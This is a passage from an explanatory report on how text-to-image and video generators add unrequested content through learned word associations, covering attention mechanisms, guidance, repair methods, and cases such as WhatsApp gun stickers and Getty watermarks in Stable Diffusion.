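Mixing can also make an object disappear. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation* that Stable Diffusion 1.5 leaves out the train when given the prompt "rusty tracks with an old train". When given "an old train with rusty tracks", which means the same thing, it draws both. It can also draw either object by itself, so they looked for the fault in the text encoder.

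CLIP's text encoder updates each token using only that token and the ones before it, so "train" can draw on "tracks" in the first prompt but not in the second. When the encoder updated "train" in the first prompt, it gave more weight to "tracks" (0.061) than to "train" itself (0.055). When it updated "tracks", the last word of the second prompt, it gave "train" only a little over half the weight it gave "tracks". The researchers connect this difference to the fact that a train nearly always has tracks under it, while tracks are often empty. The two words then get such similar representations that the generator concentrates both on the same part of the picture and draws a single object there.

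Attention weights from a single pair of prompts are thin evidence, but the repair makes the explanation more convincing. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned one self-attention layer of the text encoder so that the missing object's token depended less on the word that dominated it. They left the image generator alone, and the missing objects came back. (They also changed the guidance, which accounts for part of the improvement.)

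Human raters found a much larger improvement than the automated evaluation did. For the automated evaluation, the researchers generated 50 images for each of 30 prompts, had a vision-language model describe every image, and scored how well the description matched the prompt. The average rose only from 75.7 to 76.4 out of 100, well within the spread of the scores. Human ratings of the match rose from 1.86 to 3.60 out of 5, though the raters saw images for only six prompts. A user would probably agree with the raters, because a missing train is obvious in a picture but can be a small difference in a written description. A practical limitation of the method is that the fine-tuning targets a particular word, so someone has to notice first that the train is missing.

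The kind of link that makes a model leave out the train can also make it replace a requested object with an unrequested one. Only the replacement is a spurious association in the strict sense, because the omission adds nothing to the image. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that models asked for "a tea cup of iced coke" usually draw a glass, because iced coke and glasses tend to appear together in training data.

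### How each part of the picture draws on every word

The generator uses the encoded prompt at every denoising step, through an operation known as *cross-attention*. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) describes it as the place where the features of the text and of the picture come together. Newer designs vary, but *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026) states that modern diffusion models still rely heavily on it. The usual formula, as *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) gives it, is

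M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = M × V

The model treats the unfinished picture as a grid of regions. For each region it computes a list of d numbers, the *query*, which forms one row of Q. For each token it computes a *key*, a row of K, and a *value*, a row of V. The key determines how well the token matches a region, and the value is the content the token contributes. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for every combination of region and token, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax converts each region's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the region receives the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

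In a picture of "a howling wolf at midday", the word "howling" might score 2 for a patch of sky, while "wolf" and "midday" score 1 each. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the small words. The softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72. It then divides each result by their sum, which gives weights of 58%, 21% and 21%. More than half of what the text contributes to this patch of sky comes from "howling", although the user applied that word to the wolf.

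The formula has no term for grammar, and because a softmax weight is never exactly zero, every word contributes at least a little to every region. The model has to learn from its training pictures to limit the effect of "howling" to the wolf, but training does little to encourage this if many of those pictures show a moon.

The weights of one token across all regions form an *attention map*, which researchers can display as a picture. Huberman and colleagues found that "howling" had strong weights on both the wolf's mouth and the moon, and that "dragon" had strong weights on flames the prompt had not mentioned. For the woman writing with a dart, the maps of "writing" and "dart" overlapped around her hand. "Writing" had the larger weights there, which is consistent with the pen the model drew.

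These maps suggest a cause but don't prove it, because the query for a region depends on what the picture already contains. "Howling" may have a strong weight on the moon partly because the moon is already there. The experiment in which the researchers replaced the wolf and the bat with a dog and a bird is better evidence of a cause, because changing the words changed the scene from night to day.

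Besides cross-attention, a word can affect the image through the generator's self-attention layers, in which regions of the image exchange information. Content that a word produces in one region can therefore influence another. Some models, such as Google's Imagen, also add the text tokens to these layers.

### Leakage between objects

Researchers call it *leakage* when a property that the prompt gives to one object also appears on another. In the DALL·E 3 concert picture, for example, "Asian", applied to the guitarist, also affected the violinist, but "African" did not.

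The prompts had the same grammar, and both left the violinist's ethnicity open, so the difference must come from what the model has learned about the two words. Pictures with one Asian person may more often show other Asian people, but OpenAI did not investigate this. Its remedy was to have the language model describe everyone in the scene, on the theory that other words would then have less influence on how the violinist looks.

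*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* reports rates based on 12 images per prompt. All 12 images for "a fish and a gold ingot" showed a golden fish, and none did for "a fish and an ingot". Across six such pairs, the leaked property appeared in 97.2% of the test-prompt images and 15.2% of the control images, which gives A = 0.82. In another ten pairs, the leak came from an object instead of a property, and the rates were 92.5% and 6.6%, so A = 0.86.

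Some of the controls are weaker than others. "A zebra and a street" produced a zebra crossing in 10 of 12 images, and the control, "a zebra and a gravel street", produced none. But gravel streets hardly ever have crossings, so the control would have produced none regardless of what "zebra" contributes. "A horse and a street" would have been a better control. The researchers also wrote their prompts by hand to bring out the effect, so the percentages indicate how strong leakage can be but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

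The researchers also found that a word's second meaning can appear in an image when the word isn't in the prompt. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, sometimes with a blurred border between them, while "A bird and a construction site" did not. They suggest that the model maps the description to the concept of a crane before it generates the image, and that this concept includes both meanings. If so, the association belongs to the concept rather than the word, and replacing a word with a description of the same thing may not remove it.

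A better model can show more leakage than a worse one. DALL·E mini, a much smaller model than DALL·E 2, drew only the most common meaning of an ambiguous word. Stable Diffusion seemed to leak less than DALL·E 2, but often because it left out parts of the prompt.

A single word can affect more than the objects next to it. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia compared prompts that differed only in a gender word, such as "man", "woman" or "person", and traced the effect from the encoded text to the finished image. Changing the word changed the objects in the scene and the overall layout as well as the person's apparent gender. Images from neutral prompts were also more similar to those from masculine prompts than to those from feminine ones. The effect resembles the park scene in which "Japanese" altered the background, but the researchers tested this one systematically.

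The shift in layout is consistent with the gender word influencing the first few denoising steps, which determine the composition. A tester who checks only the faces would miss most of the difference.

Even a string that isn't a word can have associations. Daras and Dimakis reported in 2022 that DALL·E 2 sometimes drew gibberish text in its images, and that some of this text produced consistent subjects when used as a prompt. For example, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" tended to produce birds. They described this as a hidden vocabulary. Critics replied that the subject often changed when the string was combined with other words, which wouldn't happen if it were real vocabulary, and that parts of the string resemble the Latin names of bird families.

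The critics' explanation is simpler. An encoder that works with pieces of words splits any string, even nonsense, into tokens, and each token carries associations learned from real captions. A misspelled word or an unfamiliar surname in an ordinary prompt could add unrelated content in the same way, though the experiments with gibberish don't show how often that happens.

### How guidance strengthens an association

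Diffusion systems commonly use guidance to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt, written ∅. The system then combines the estimates:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(∅))

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the system uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes. Some researchers define w differently. Tong and colleagues, for example, write the formula as (1 + w)ε(c) − wε(∅), so their setting of 7.5 corresponds to 8.5 here.

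To see what this does to an association, it helps to think in probabilities. Apart from its sign and scale, the noise estimate is the direction in which the logarithm of the picture's probability rises fastest. Adding and subtracting noise estimates therefore amounts to adding and subtracting log-probabilities, which means multiplying and dividing the probabilities themselves. In the ideal case, the guided model draws a picture x with a probability proportional to

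p(x) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

The ratio in brackets is how much likelier the prompt makes the picture, and guidance raises it to the power w.

Suppose a feature, such as a moon, appears in 20% of all images and in 60% of those whose captions contain a certain word, and the word makes no other difference to the pictures. Any given picture with a moon is then 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times as likely among images captioned with the word as among all images, and any given picture without a moon is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 times as likely.

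| w | Weight of pictures with a moon | Weight of pictures without | Share with a moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 | 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.2 × 3³ = 5.4 | 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.1 | about 98% |

With a substitute word unconnected to moons, the share would stay at 20% at every setting. The strength of the association, A, therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.70 to 0.78, even though the training data and network stay the same.

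The formula also makes a feature rarer if the word lowers its share. If a word lowers a feature's share from 20% to 10%, guidance at w = 2 lowers it further, to about 5%. The formula most strongly exaggerates features that are common with the word but rare elsewhere. If the invented charity logo, which appeared in 30% of the pictures captioned "volunteer in Africa", appears in one in 1,000 pictures overall, the same calculation puts it in over 99% of the guided pictures at w = 2.

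Actual generators amplify associations much less than the formula predicts. Seshadri and colleagues found that 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion depicted were women, the same share as in training pictures whose captions didn't state a gender. If women make up about 45% of the people in the training data whose gender is clear, as they did in LAION-400M, the formula predicts about 1.5% at w = 2, and even less at the much higher setting Stable Diffusion normally uses. The datasets don't overlap perfectly, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

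One reason is that the formula holds for each noise level separately. The exaggerated distributions at different noise levels don't fit together as noisier and cleaner versions of a single set of pictures, so running through all the steps doesn't produce exactly the ideal distribution. The network's two estimates also contain errors, which a large w multiplies. The worked example is therefore best read as an explanation of the effect's direction, since it is a poor guide to its size. For autoregressive models, even the direction is uncertain. Developers can apply a similar formula to the probabilities of the next piece of an image, but sharpening the probabilities one piece at a time is not equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of whole pictures.

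Turning guidance down would weaken both the unwanted association and the requested content, because guidance scales every difference between the two estimates equally. Changing what the system pushes away from is more selective. Tong and colleagues use their repaired text encoder for the prompt and the original model for the other estimate, which pushes the picture away from the original model's tendencies. In a related approach, DALL·E 3 steers away from images that a classifier has flagged.

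### Repairs while the picture forms

Developers can also correct the attention maps. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) introduces SynGen, a method for prompts like "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", for which models often swap the colours. SynGen uses a grammar parser to match each description to its noun. During the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, it adjusts the unfinished picture so that the map for "pink" overlaps with the map for "sunflower" and separates from the map for "flamingo". Making these adjustments for fewer steps left too many errors, and making them for more steps blurred the images.

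Human judges found fewer misplaced attributes in images from SynGen than in those from plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. The rate fell from 69% to 24% on a simple set of prompts, from 27% to 14% on longer prompts that people had written for photographs, and from 30% to 19% on a deliberately difficult set. The first drop is the largest but probably the least representative, since those prompts only paired a coloured object with an animal or a second coloured object.

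SynGen would pull the attention map of "howling" towards the wolf, which might also weaken the word's effect on the sky. But the judges counted misplaced attributes, so their results don't show whether unrequested moons became rarer. The examples do include some leakage onto things outside the prompt, such as a plant affected by the word "spiky", which described a bowl. SynGen also cannot correct an association within a single noun, as with the dragon's flames.

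Huberman and colleagues change the prompt partway through generation instead of editing the attention maps. They build on their finding that early steps fix the layout and later steps fix the detail. GPT-4o looks for conflicts between the request and the image model's learned associations, then writes up to two temporary prompts that avoid them. For "a lion is doing a handstand", the generator first gets "a man is doing a handstand in the park" for four steps. For the next two steps, the prompt describes the man in a lion costume, and from the seventh step onwards the generator gets the original request. By then the pose is settled, so the model's association of lions with standing on all fours no longer changes it.

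The stand-in needs a suitable shape. When the researchers replaced the flying bat with a rat, the early layout had no flying animal, and the final picture showed a seated wolf with bat wings. Leaving the difficult object out until later also works poorly. A snowman added to a desert scene at the fifth step came out smaller than one present from the start, because the layout had left little room for it.

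The researchers tested the method on three collections of unusual prompts. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how well each image matched its prompt, and they rescaled the ratings to 20 to 100.

| Prompts | FLUX alone | FLUX with staged prompts | Stable Diffusion 3 alone | Stable Diffusion 3 with staged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts that defy common sense | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| The 100 hardest of these | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
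| 40 prompts written to contradict learned context | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

On the hard prompts, the average score for FLUX images rose from about 2.2 to 3.1 on the original five-point scale, so many results must still have been poor. GPT-4o wrote the temporary prompts and also scored the resulting images, which could have biased the scores in their favour. However, human raters also favoured the staged version. Across 1,464 judgments from 61 people, it matched the prompt better than plain FLUX 81% of the time and better than plain Stable Diffusion 3 70% of the time.

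Most of the benefit depends on the language model's instructions. The score on the hard prompts dropped from 62.1 to 48.0 without the 20 worked examples, and to 46.5 without the requirement to explain the conflict. The exact timing mattered less, since moving the switch by up to one step made almost no difference. Rewording can't help when the model is unable to draw something under any description, and the method failed on a glove with six fingers and a bouquet upside down in its vase.

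Staged prompts only help when the user has asked for something that conflicts with the association. "A howling wolf" contains no conflict, so the language model has nothing to fix, and the image still includes a moon. The same goes for the logo added to a volunteer's shirt. In principle, a developer could also have the language model look for likely additions, but it would then have to decide which ones the user would mind.

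### Repairs that change the model

CoInD, a training method that Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti published in 2025, tries to prevent attributes from becoming entangled in the first place. If two attributes a and b affect the picture independently, the noise estimates should satisfy

ε(a, b) = ε(a) + ε(b) − ε(∅)

which means that adding b changes the estimate by the same amount whether or not a is present. CoInD adds the squared difference between the two sides to the training loss. The researchers found that ordinary conditional diffusion models violate the equation even when the training data contain every combination of attributes, and violate it more when some combinations are missing. Models trained with the extra term followed requested combinations more accurately, including ones they had never been trained on.

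Those experiments used labelled attributes on small or simple images, such as the colour of a digit or features of a face. Free-text prompts are much harder, because a developer would have to choose which of the many possible pairs of words should be independent. Many shouldn't be, since "polar" ought to change what "bear" looks like. CoInD also separates only labelled attributes, so a logo that no caption mentions could remain associated with "Africa".

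*Concept erasure* goes further and fine-tunes a finished model so that it no longer draws something. In a well-known version from 2023, Gandikota and colleagues trained the model's estimate for an unwanted concept c towards

ε(∅) − η(ε(c) − ε(∅))

where η is a positive number. This is the guidance formula with a negative w. The prompt for the concept now pushes the picture away from it, and the change is permanent, so users don't have to set anything. In the idealised example, a word that had raised the share of moons from 20% to 60% would lower it to 4% at η = 1.

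The researchers used this to remove artists' styles, nudity and whole classes of objects. They acknowledged that completely removing a broad concept also interferes with other concepts. This interference is hard to avoid if related words share parts of their representations, as the crane experiment suggests.

Erasure can be a poor fix for a spurious association because it removes a feature everywhere, while the fault is the link between that feature and a particular word. Erasing moons would remove the unwanted moon above the wolf, but it would also spoil "a full moon over the sea", where the user wants one. Erasure makes more sense for something that nobody should get from any prompt, such as a stock agency's watermark.

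### What newer systems get right

In 2022, a horse riding an astronaut was a standard example of a request that image generators got wrong. They put the astronaut on the horse, as in nearly every picture of a person and a horse. The leading systems of 2026 draw it correctly. Better text encoders, fuller training captions and language models that plan the picture may all have contributed, but it is hard to say how much each did without comparisons that change one at a time.

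This is clear progress on prompts that contradict an association, but it is much weaker evidence of progress on prompts that leave the matter open. The astronaut prompt states who rides whom, so anyone can check whether the picture follows it. If a prompt asks for a howling wolf without mentioning a moon, a picture that includes one doesn't contradict the prompt. A system could draw every impossible rider correctly, add a moon to every howling wolf, and still get full marks on a test of how well it follows instructions.

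## Harmful and misleading images from ordinary prompts

When a model adds a gun, a half-naked body or a real organisation's logo that the prompt didn't ask for, the picture can offend people or lead them to false conclusions. Evidence of such outputs comes from developers' safety documents, newspapers, academics and one long court case, but few of these sources include careful counts. Most establish that a model produced the output, while the learned association behind it is usually inferred.

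### Sexualised pictures

Besides the picnic prompt, OpenAI gave two examples of harmless prompts that didn't call for bare skin but could lead the early version of DALL·E 3 to draw suggestive images. One began "Sarah's face captured in detail" and described her mouth wide open and her arms folded near her chest, as if she were shocked. The other was "two men chasing a woman as she runs away".

OpenAI didn't report which words were responsible. One plausible mechanism is that a phrase can be rare in ordinary captions but fairly common in pornographic ones. In an invented example, a training set of a million pictures includes 5,000 pornographic ones, and "wide-open mouth" appears in the captions of 50 of these and of 100 other pictures. Pornography then makes up only 0.5% of the whole set but a third of the pictures with that phrase. A filter that removes 90% of the pornography leaves 5 pornographic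 pictures with the phrase and 100 harmless ones. A model that had learned these proportions would still produce pornography about once in every 20 innocent uses of the phrase.

The problem affected women more than men, probably because more of the phrases people use about women also appear in sexual captions. OpenAI cites a 2023 study by Robert Wolfe and colleagues, which found a bias towards sexual objectification in models trained on captioned web images. That study didn't examine DALL·E 3, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Replacing "Sarah" with "Samuel" in the prompt and counting the results would have shown how much the woman's name contributed, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

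For the released version, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.7% on a set of prompts assembled to provoke unintended suggestive images. It gave no rate for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI called the set "adversarial", but the prompts themselves were harmless. GPT-4 wrote some of them because real examples were hard to find. The rate for ordinary users should therefore be lower than 0.7%. But OpenAI used classifiers to judge the images in its evaluations, so any suggestive images they missed would not have counted.

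The company relied mainly on its classifier for finished images, and it justified the effort by citing research that links objectifying imagery to worse psychological and physical well-being among girls and women. That research covers media in general, and a single sexualised picture of a picnic is unlikely to have much effect. The concern is more convincing for a service that produces millions of pictures and sexualises women more often than men.

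### Guns on WhatsApp stickers

In November 2023, The Guardian tested a WhatsApp feature that turned typed words into cartoon stickers. According to Arab News' *WhatsApp's sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including 'Palestine'* (2023), the prompts "Palestine", "Palestinian" and "Muslim boy Palestinian" returned pictures of boys with guns, although none of the prompts mentions a weapon and "Palestine" doesn't mention a person. The prompt "Israeli boy" returned children playing football and reading.

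All three Palestinian prompts produced a weapon in some form, but Mezha.Media's *WhatsApp AI creates an image of a boy with a gun* (2023) notes that the results varied from user to user. It is therefore hard to say how often an ordinary user would have seen a weapon. The OECD's incident record, *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts*, lists about 30 news articles, but most of their headlines describe the same few prompts, so they shouldn't count as 30 independent tests.

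Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it was aware of the problem and was addressing it. It also pointed out that it had warned at launch that the models could return inaccurate results. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD record, Meta employees had also flagged the stickers.

"Muslim boy Palestinian" states a religion as well as a nationality, so it and "Israeli boy" are not quite a counterfactual pair. But "Palestinian" produced images of weapons even without the word "Muslim", so the nationality alone was probably enough. A likely source of the association is news photography, where captions that mention Palestinians often accompany pictures of armed conflict. Descriptions of Middle Eastern men in LAION-400M show a similar pattern, but it is unknown whether Meta's training data did too.

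Another of The Guardian's prompts, "Israeli army", is harder to explain this way. It returned soldiers who smiled or prayed and carried no weapons. News photographs of soldiers from any country show plenty of rifles, so a model that simply followed its training data should have drawn some. Perhaps the word "army" triggered a safeguard against weapons, or a language model rewrote the prompt to make it cheerful enough for a sticker, and neither happened with "Palestinian" because nobody at Meta had thought of the word as risky. This is speculation, but it would mean that the contrast came partly from uneven safeguards and partly from the training data, and that Meta needed to fix both.

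### White saviours and charity logos

Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, gave the image generator Midjourney 5.1 the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". One picture showed an elephant as a doctor, supervising the children. Others reproduced what critics call the "white saviour" image, familiar from charity advertising, in which generous outsiders care for suffering African children.

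The elephant almost certainly comes from the word "Africa", since neither doctors nor children have much to do with elephants. Naming another continent in the prompt would be an easy way to confirm this. The white doctors are harder to attribute to one word, because they may come from the combination of "help" and "Africa". The article is a commentary that shows a few selected pictures, so we can't tell from it how common either result was.

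In December 2025, The Guardian reported a similar result from a much newer system, Google's Nano Banana Pro. For the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa", nearly all the images showed a white woman as the volunteer, and some included the logos of charities that the prompt hadn't mentioned. A newspaper's test of a single prompt can't establish how often the generator adds logos in general. But a white volunteer in nearly every image is a strong pattern, since the prompt doesn't specify the volunteer's race.

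Both additions probably come from the many photographs that charities publish of their volunteers at work, often in branded shirts. If the captions don't mention the shirts, the model associates the logo with the words they do contain. A white volunteer is one of many acceptable ways to fill in the prompt, and becomes a stereotype only when the model hardly ever draws anyone else. But a real charity's logo is misleading even in a single picture, because it suggests that the charity took part in or approved of a scene that never happened.

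Aid organisations are among the most likely users of such prompts. Alenichev and colleagues list Amnesty International, Plan International, Charity Right and the World Health Organization among those that had already used generated images in their publicity. Generated images are cheap, and organisations that use them do not need to photograph vulnerable people or ask for their consent. An organisation that overlooked a small logo on a sleeve could publish a picture that appears to show another charity's staff.

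Not everyone agrees on what would solve the problem. Alenichev and colleagues see the output as a predictable result of the real pictures people have published for decades. Using a search engine, they took less than a minute to find a volunteering website that offered elephants as part of the "real Ghana experience". In their view, correcting datasets and algorithms is a short-term comfort that may even hide the larger problem, which is the real imagery and the history behind it.

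Adjusting a generator probably won't change how charities have photographed Africa, but that is a weak reason to leave it alone. A user who wants a picture of a Kenyan nurse benefits from a model that can draw one without repeated prompting. The reason is even weaker for logos, which a developer could remove without settling how to represent a continent.

Stereotypes can also be harder to notice. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who matched conventional ideals of beauty, for example when given the prompt "Three women as they ascend stairs". One such picture would not seem faulty, so the problem is only visible across many pictures, when almost all the women are slim.

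### Watermarks and the Getty case

The most thorough public examination of unrequested content concerns watermarks. The stock photo company Getty Images and its subsidiary iStock put grey banners with their names across free previews. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew these banners on its own pictures, often distorted.

The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records several prompts typed by real users. With version 2.1 of the model, "photo of two girls hugging" returned a picture with a Getty watermark. A request for a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom also produced one. That user complained that half the images had something like the Getty stamp on them. Some form of it remained even when the user entered "text" as a negative prompt, which steers the image away from whatever it names. Another user said that watermarks "come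 up pretty often when you don't specify any style".

Getty also submitted experiments by its expert, Professor Farid, on seven versions of the model. Some prompts were captions from Getty's websites, some were ChatGPT's rewordings of those captions, and a witness for Getty wrote the rest. Getty relied on 16 to 22 watermarked images from each of the five older versions. About 2,600 attempts with the two newer versions, Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6, produced none. Later experiments produced one from XL and three from version 1.6.

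The made-up prompts most clearly suggest a link between watermarks and particular words. The witness guessed that "news photo" and "vector art" might bring out watermarks. In versions 1.2 to 1.4, prompts with "news photo" returned the Getty watermark, and a prompt with "vector art" returned the iStock one. A real user's prompt for a factory in the style of "vector art" had also returned an iStock watermark. Each phrase fits the brand, since Getty is known for news photographs and iStock's library includes vector illustrations. The words seem to have determined which watermark appeared, although nobody reported running the same prompts without them.

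These experiments can't show how often watermarks appeared in normal use. Stability AI called them contrived, and its expert, Professor Brox, accepted them only as "a proof of existence". Farid largely agreed, saying he would have needed many more images per prompt and an enormous range of prompts to estimate a probability. Both experts thought Getty's prompts probably overstated the problem, because a model trained on Getty's captions is more likely to draw a watermark when prompted with one of them.

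The experiments are better evidence that the newer versions had improved. None of the 2,600 attempts produced a watermark, which would be unlikely if the attempts were independent and the true rate for such prompts was above about one in 900. Brox thought Stability had probably found a better way to remove watermarked pictures from the training data.

An internal chat at Stability shows why removal is difficult. During the development of Stable Diffusion XL, a comic-style picture of a steampunk musician came out with a Getty watermark. One participant called it a fluke, since the team had already removed Getty's pictures, and blamed "people copying Getty images to Pinterest". Removing pictures by their web address would miss those copies. A filter based on image content could catch many of them, but not all.

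The judge, Joanna Smith, had to decide whether any of this infringed Getty's trade marks in the UK. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* reports that there was no evidence that any UK user had generated a watermark. Smith accepted evidence from users elsewhere, because nothing suggested that the model worked differently in different countries. Stability also conceded that the number of watermarks from the version 1 models was "non-trivial".

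Smith found infringement in specific pictures from early versions of the model. According to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*, she called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and said she couldn't determine that infringement was widespread. Getty Images and Stability AI both claimed victory.

The case is strong evidence that ordinary prompts produced watermarks, but only weak evidence of how often they did. The evidence was enough for the court because Getty had to prove only that each version of the model had produced at least one picture with the relevant mark, and Stability did not argue that the number of such pictures was too small to matter.

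### How a memorised image differs from an association

The experts in the Getty case attributed the watermarks to *memorisation*. The word usually refers more narrowly to a model's near-exact reproduction of a particular training image.

In theory, a diffusion model that reduced its error on a finite training set as far as possible would only reproduce the training pictures, each as often as it occurs with the given caption. Real generators can't fit hundreds of millions of pictures that closely, so they mostly learn patterns that many pictures share. They still reproduce some pictures almost whole, mainly heavily duplicated ones, as DALL·E 2 did. According to the experts, they may also reproduce unusual pictures, because a model can't easily represent these together with others.

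A tester who only counts logos can't tell memorisation from a general association. If the 300 logos in the invented "volunteer in Africa" set come from 300 different photographs, a model that reproduces the proportions will draw many different volunteers with the same logo. If they come from 300 copies of one press photograph, it will draw the same person in the same pose with that logo. The association strength, A, is the same in both cases.

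The tester has to compare the outputs with each other to tell the two apart. Images that start from different random noise should differ in composition. If they are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised an image, and a search of the training data may find it.

A watermark is an intermediate case, because the model reproduces one design closely but puts it on new pictures.

| | General association | Repeated mark | Memorised image |
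|---|---|---|---|
| What the outputs have in common | A type of content, such as white volunteers | One design on otherwise different pictures | Nearly the whole picture |
| Likely source in the training data | Many varied pictures with similar captions | Many different pictures with the same mark | Many copies of one picture |
| Effect of removing duplicate pictures | Small | Small | Large |

The experts' account fits this division. They reasoned that a model must be trained on a diverse set of pictures with the same watermark to learn the watermark separately. If the watermark appeared on only one picture, repeated many times, the model would memorise the whole picture. They cited a study by Carlini and colleagues that found memorised images with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates, but they couldn't say whether learning a watermark takes a similar number of repetitions.

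Memorised pictures and watermarks also differ in the prompts that produce them. A memorised picture is fairly easy to retrieve for anyone who knows its caption, because the training data paired the same words with the same picture every time. Watermarks appeared with thousands of unrelated captions, so the experts found it less clear which prompt would produce one. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to enter the caption of a memorised picture by chance, but can get a watermark when asking for two girls hugging.

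The distinction also matters legally, because copying a photograph may infringe copyright, while putting a watermark on a new picture may infringe a trade mark. Getty initially made both claims. It dropped its claim about copied pictures in the output after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an infringing copy, because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

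Smith rejected that argument on the ground that Stable Diffusion doesn't "store or reproduce any Copyright Works". Getty hadn't claimed that the model contained copies of its pictures, so despite the experts' evidence on memorisation, the court didn't need to decide whether a model that can reproduce a photograph in some sense contains it.

In December 2025, Smith allowed Getty to appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

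### Unrequested characters and famous people

Models can also produce well-known characters that the prompt doesn't name. In 2024, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported that generic prompts returned recognisable characters from films and games, and a study by He and co-authors examined the same behaviour. In that study, the prompt "videogame, plumber" produced Nintendo's Mario.

The words "videogame" and "plumber" don't name Mario, but almost every picture of a plumber from a video game shows him. A model trained on many pictures of him in different poses can draw him in a new one without having memorised any particular picture. Like a watermark, his design stays much the same while the rest of the picture changes.

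Whether Mario is a mistake here is debatable, since most people who type "videogame, plumber" probably have him in mind. But a small game studio that wants an original plumber doesn't want Mario, and it may not recognise a less famous character when the model supplies one. The researchers also chose prompts that pointed to particular characters, so their examples resemble Getty's experiments. The examples show that a prompt can produce a protected character without naming it, but they are little evidence of how often users get one by accident.

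Similarly, OpenAI warned that some common objects are so strongly associated with a brand that DALL·E 3 may include branded content when rendering a realistic scene. OpenAI partly addresses this by rewriting prompts to describe branded objects in generic terms.

OpenAI found the same problem with real people. In a trial of an early version of DALL·E 3 with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures. Many users had presumably asked for them, but the model occasionally drew a public figure whom the prompt didn't name, and could do so for a prompt as general as "a famous pop-star".

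OpenAI's illustrations are more complicated than they first appear. One user prompt asked for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, playing the ukulele. The rewriting step replaced his name with "a political leader". Another replaced LeBron James with "a professional basketball player", and a third turned Nelson Mandela into "a well-respected elderly black politician". OpenAI presents these as cases in which the model drew public figures without an explicit request. That is true of the prompts that reached the image generator, but the original prompts had named the people. (OpenAI labels these prompts "synthetic", so GPT-4 probably wrote them.)

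The examples still show that removing a name from a prompt may not remove the person from the image, much as a description of a long-legged, long-necked bird could still produce both meanings of "crane". This is probably because a few celebrities dominate the pictures that match such descriptions. The remaining details may also help to identify the person. For instance, the Mandela prompt kept the elderly politician's race, along with the Black Panther suit, which has no obvious connection to Mandela.

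The harm from an accidental likeness depends on what the picture shows. A made-up basketball player who happens to look like LeBron James may not embarrass anyone, but a realistic picture of an unnamed politician in handcuffs could pass for evidence that the real politician he resembles was arrested. The person who made the picture may share it without noticing the resemblance.

OpenAI responded with refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier to detect public figures in finished images. It then tested the release version on two sets of 500 prompts. The first set contained explicit requests for public figures, written by GPT-4. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's images for these prompts and in none of the release version's.

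The second set came from the trial and is closer to the problem of unrequested people, because its prompts asked for public figures less explicitly. OpenAI had selected them because they were likely to produce public figures anyway. About 0.7% of the prompts, or three or four out of 500, produced a picture of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image system blocked another 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% or so produced a picture without a public figure. On these prompts, OpenAI prevented most of the unwanted likenesses, largely by not giving the user a picture.

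## Spurious associations in generated sound and video

A video generator has to fill in more than an image generator. The prompt "a police officer on a city street" doesn't specify what the officer looks like, how the officer moves, whether the officer speaks or what else is audible. Training captions also omit much of this. One sentence can describe a good part of a photograph, but the same sentence attached to a clip with sound will probably leave out the music, the traffic and most of the speech. A model trained on such clips can learn to associate all of these sounds with the few words in the caption.

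Much of the sound that models add by association is welcome. Google's Genie 4, which generates scenes that users can change as they watch, adds sound to fit the setting. *Google's New AI World Model Can Generate Human Voices, Not Just Video* (Wright, 2026) quotes the company's examples of wind in the trees and waves at the beach, which suit their scenes just as ice suits a picture of a penguin.

Johnson (2025), in *Google's Veo 3 AI video generator is a slop monger's dream*, describes a Veo 3 clip of police officers near a body under a white sheet. The prompt contained no dialogue, but in the video an officer says "We need to clear the street" while her lips stay still. The line suits the scene, so a learned association is a likely cause, though one clip can't show which words in the prompt were responsible. Viewers who mistook such a clip for news footage would assume that a real officer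 had said it.

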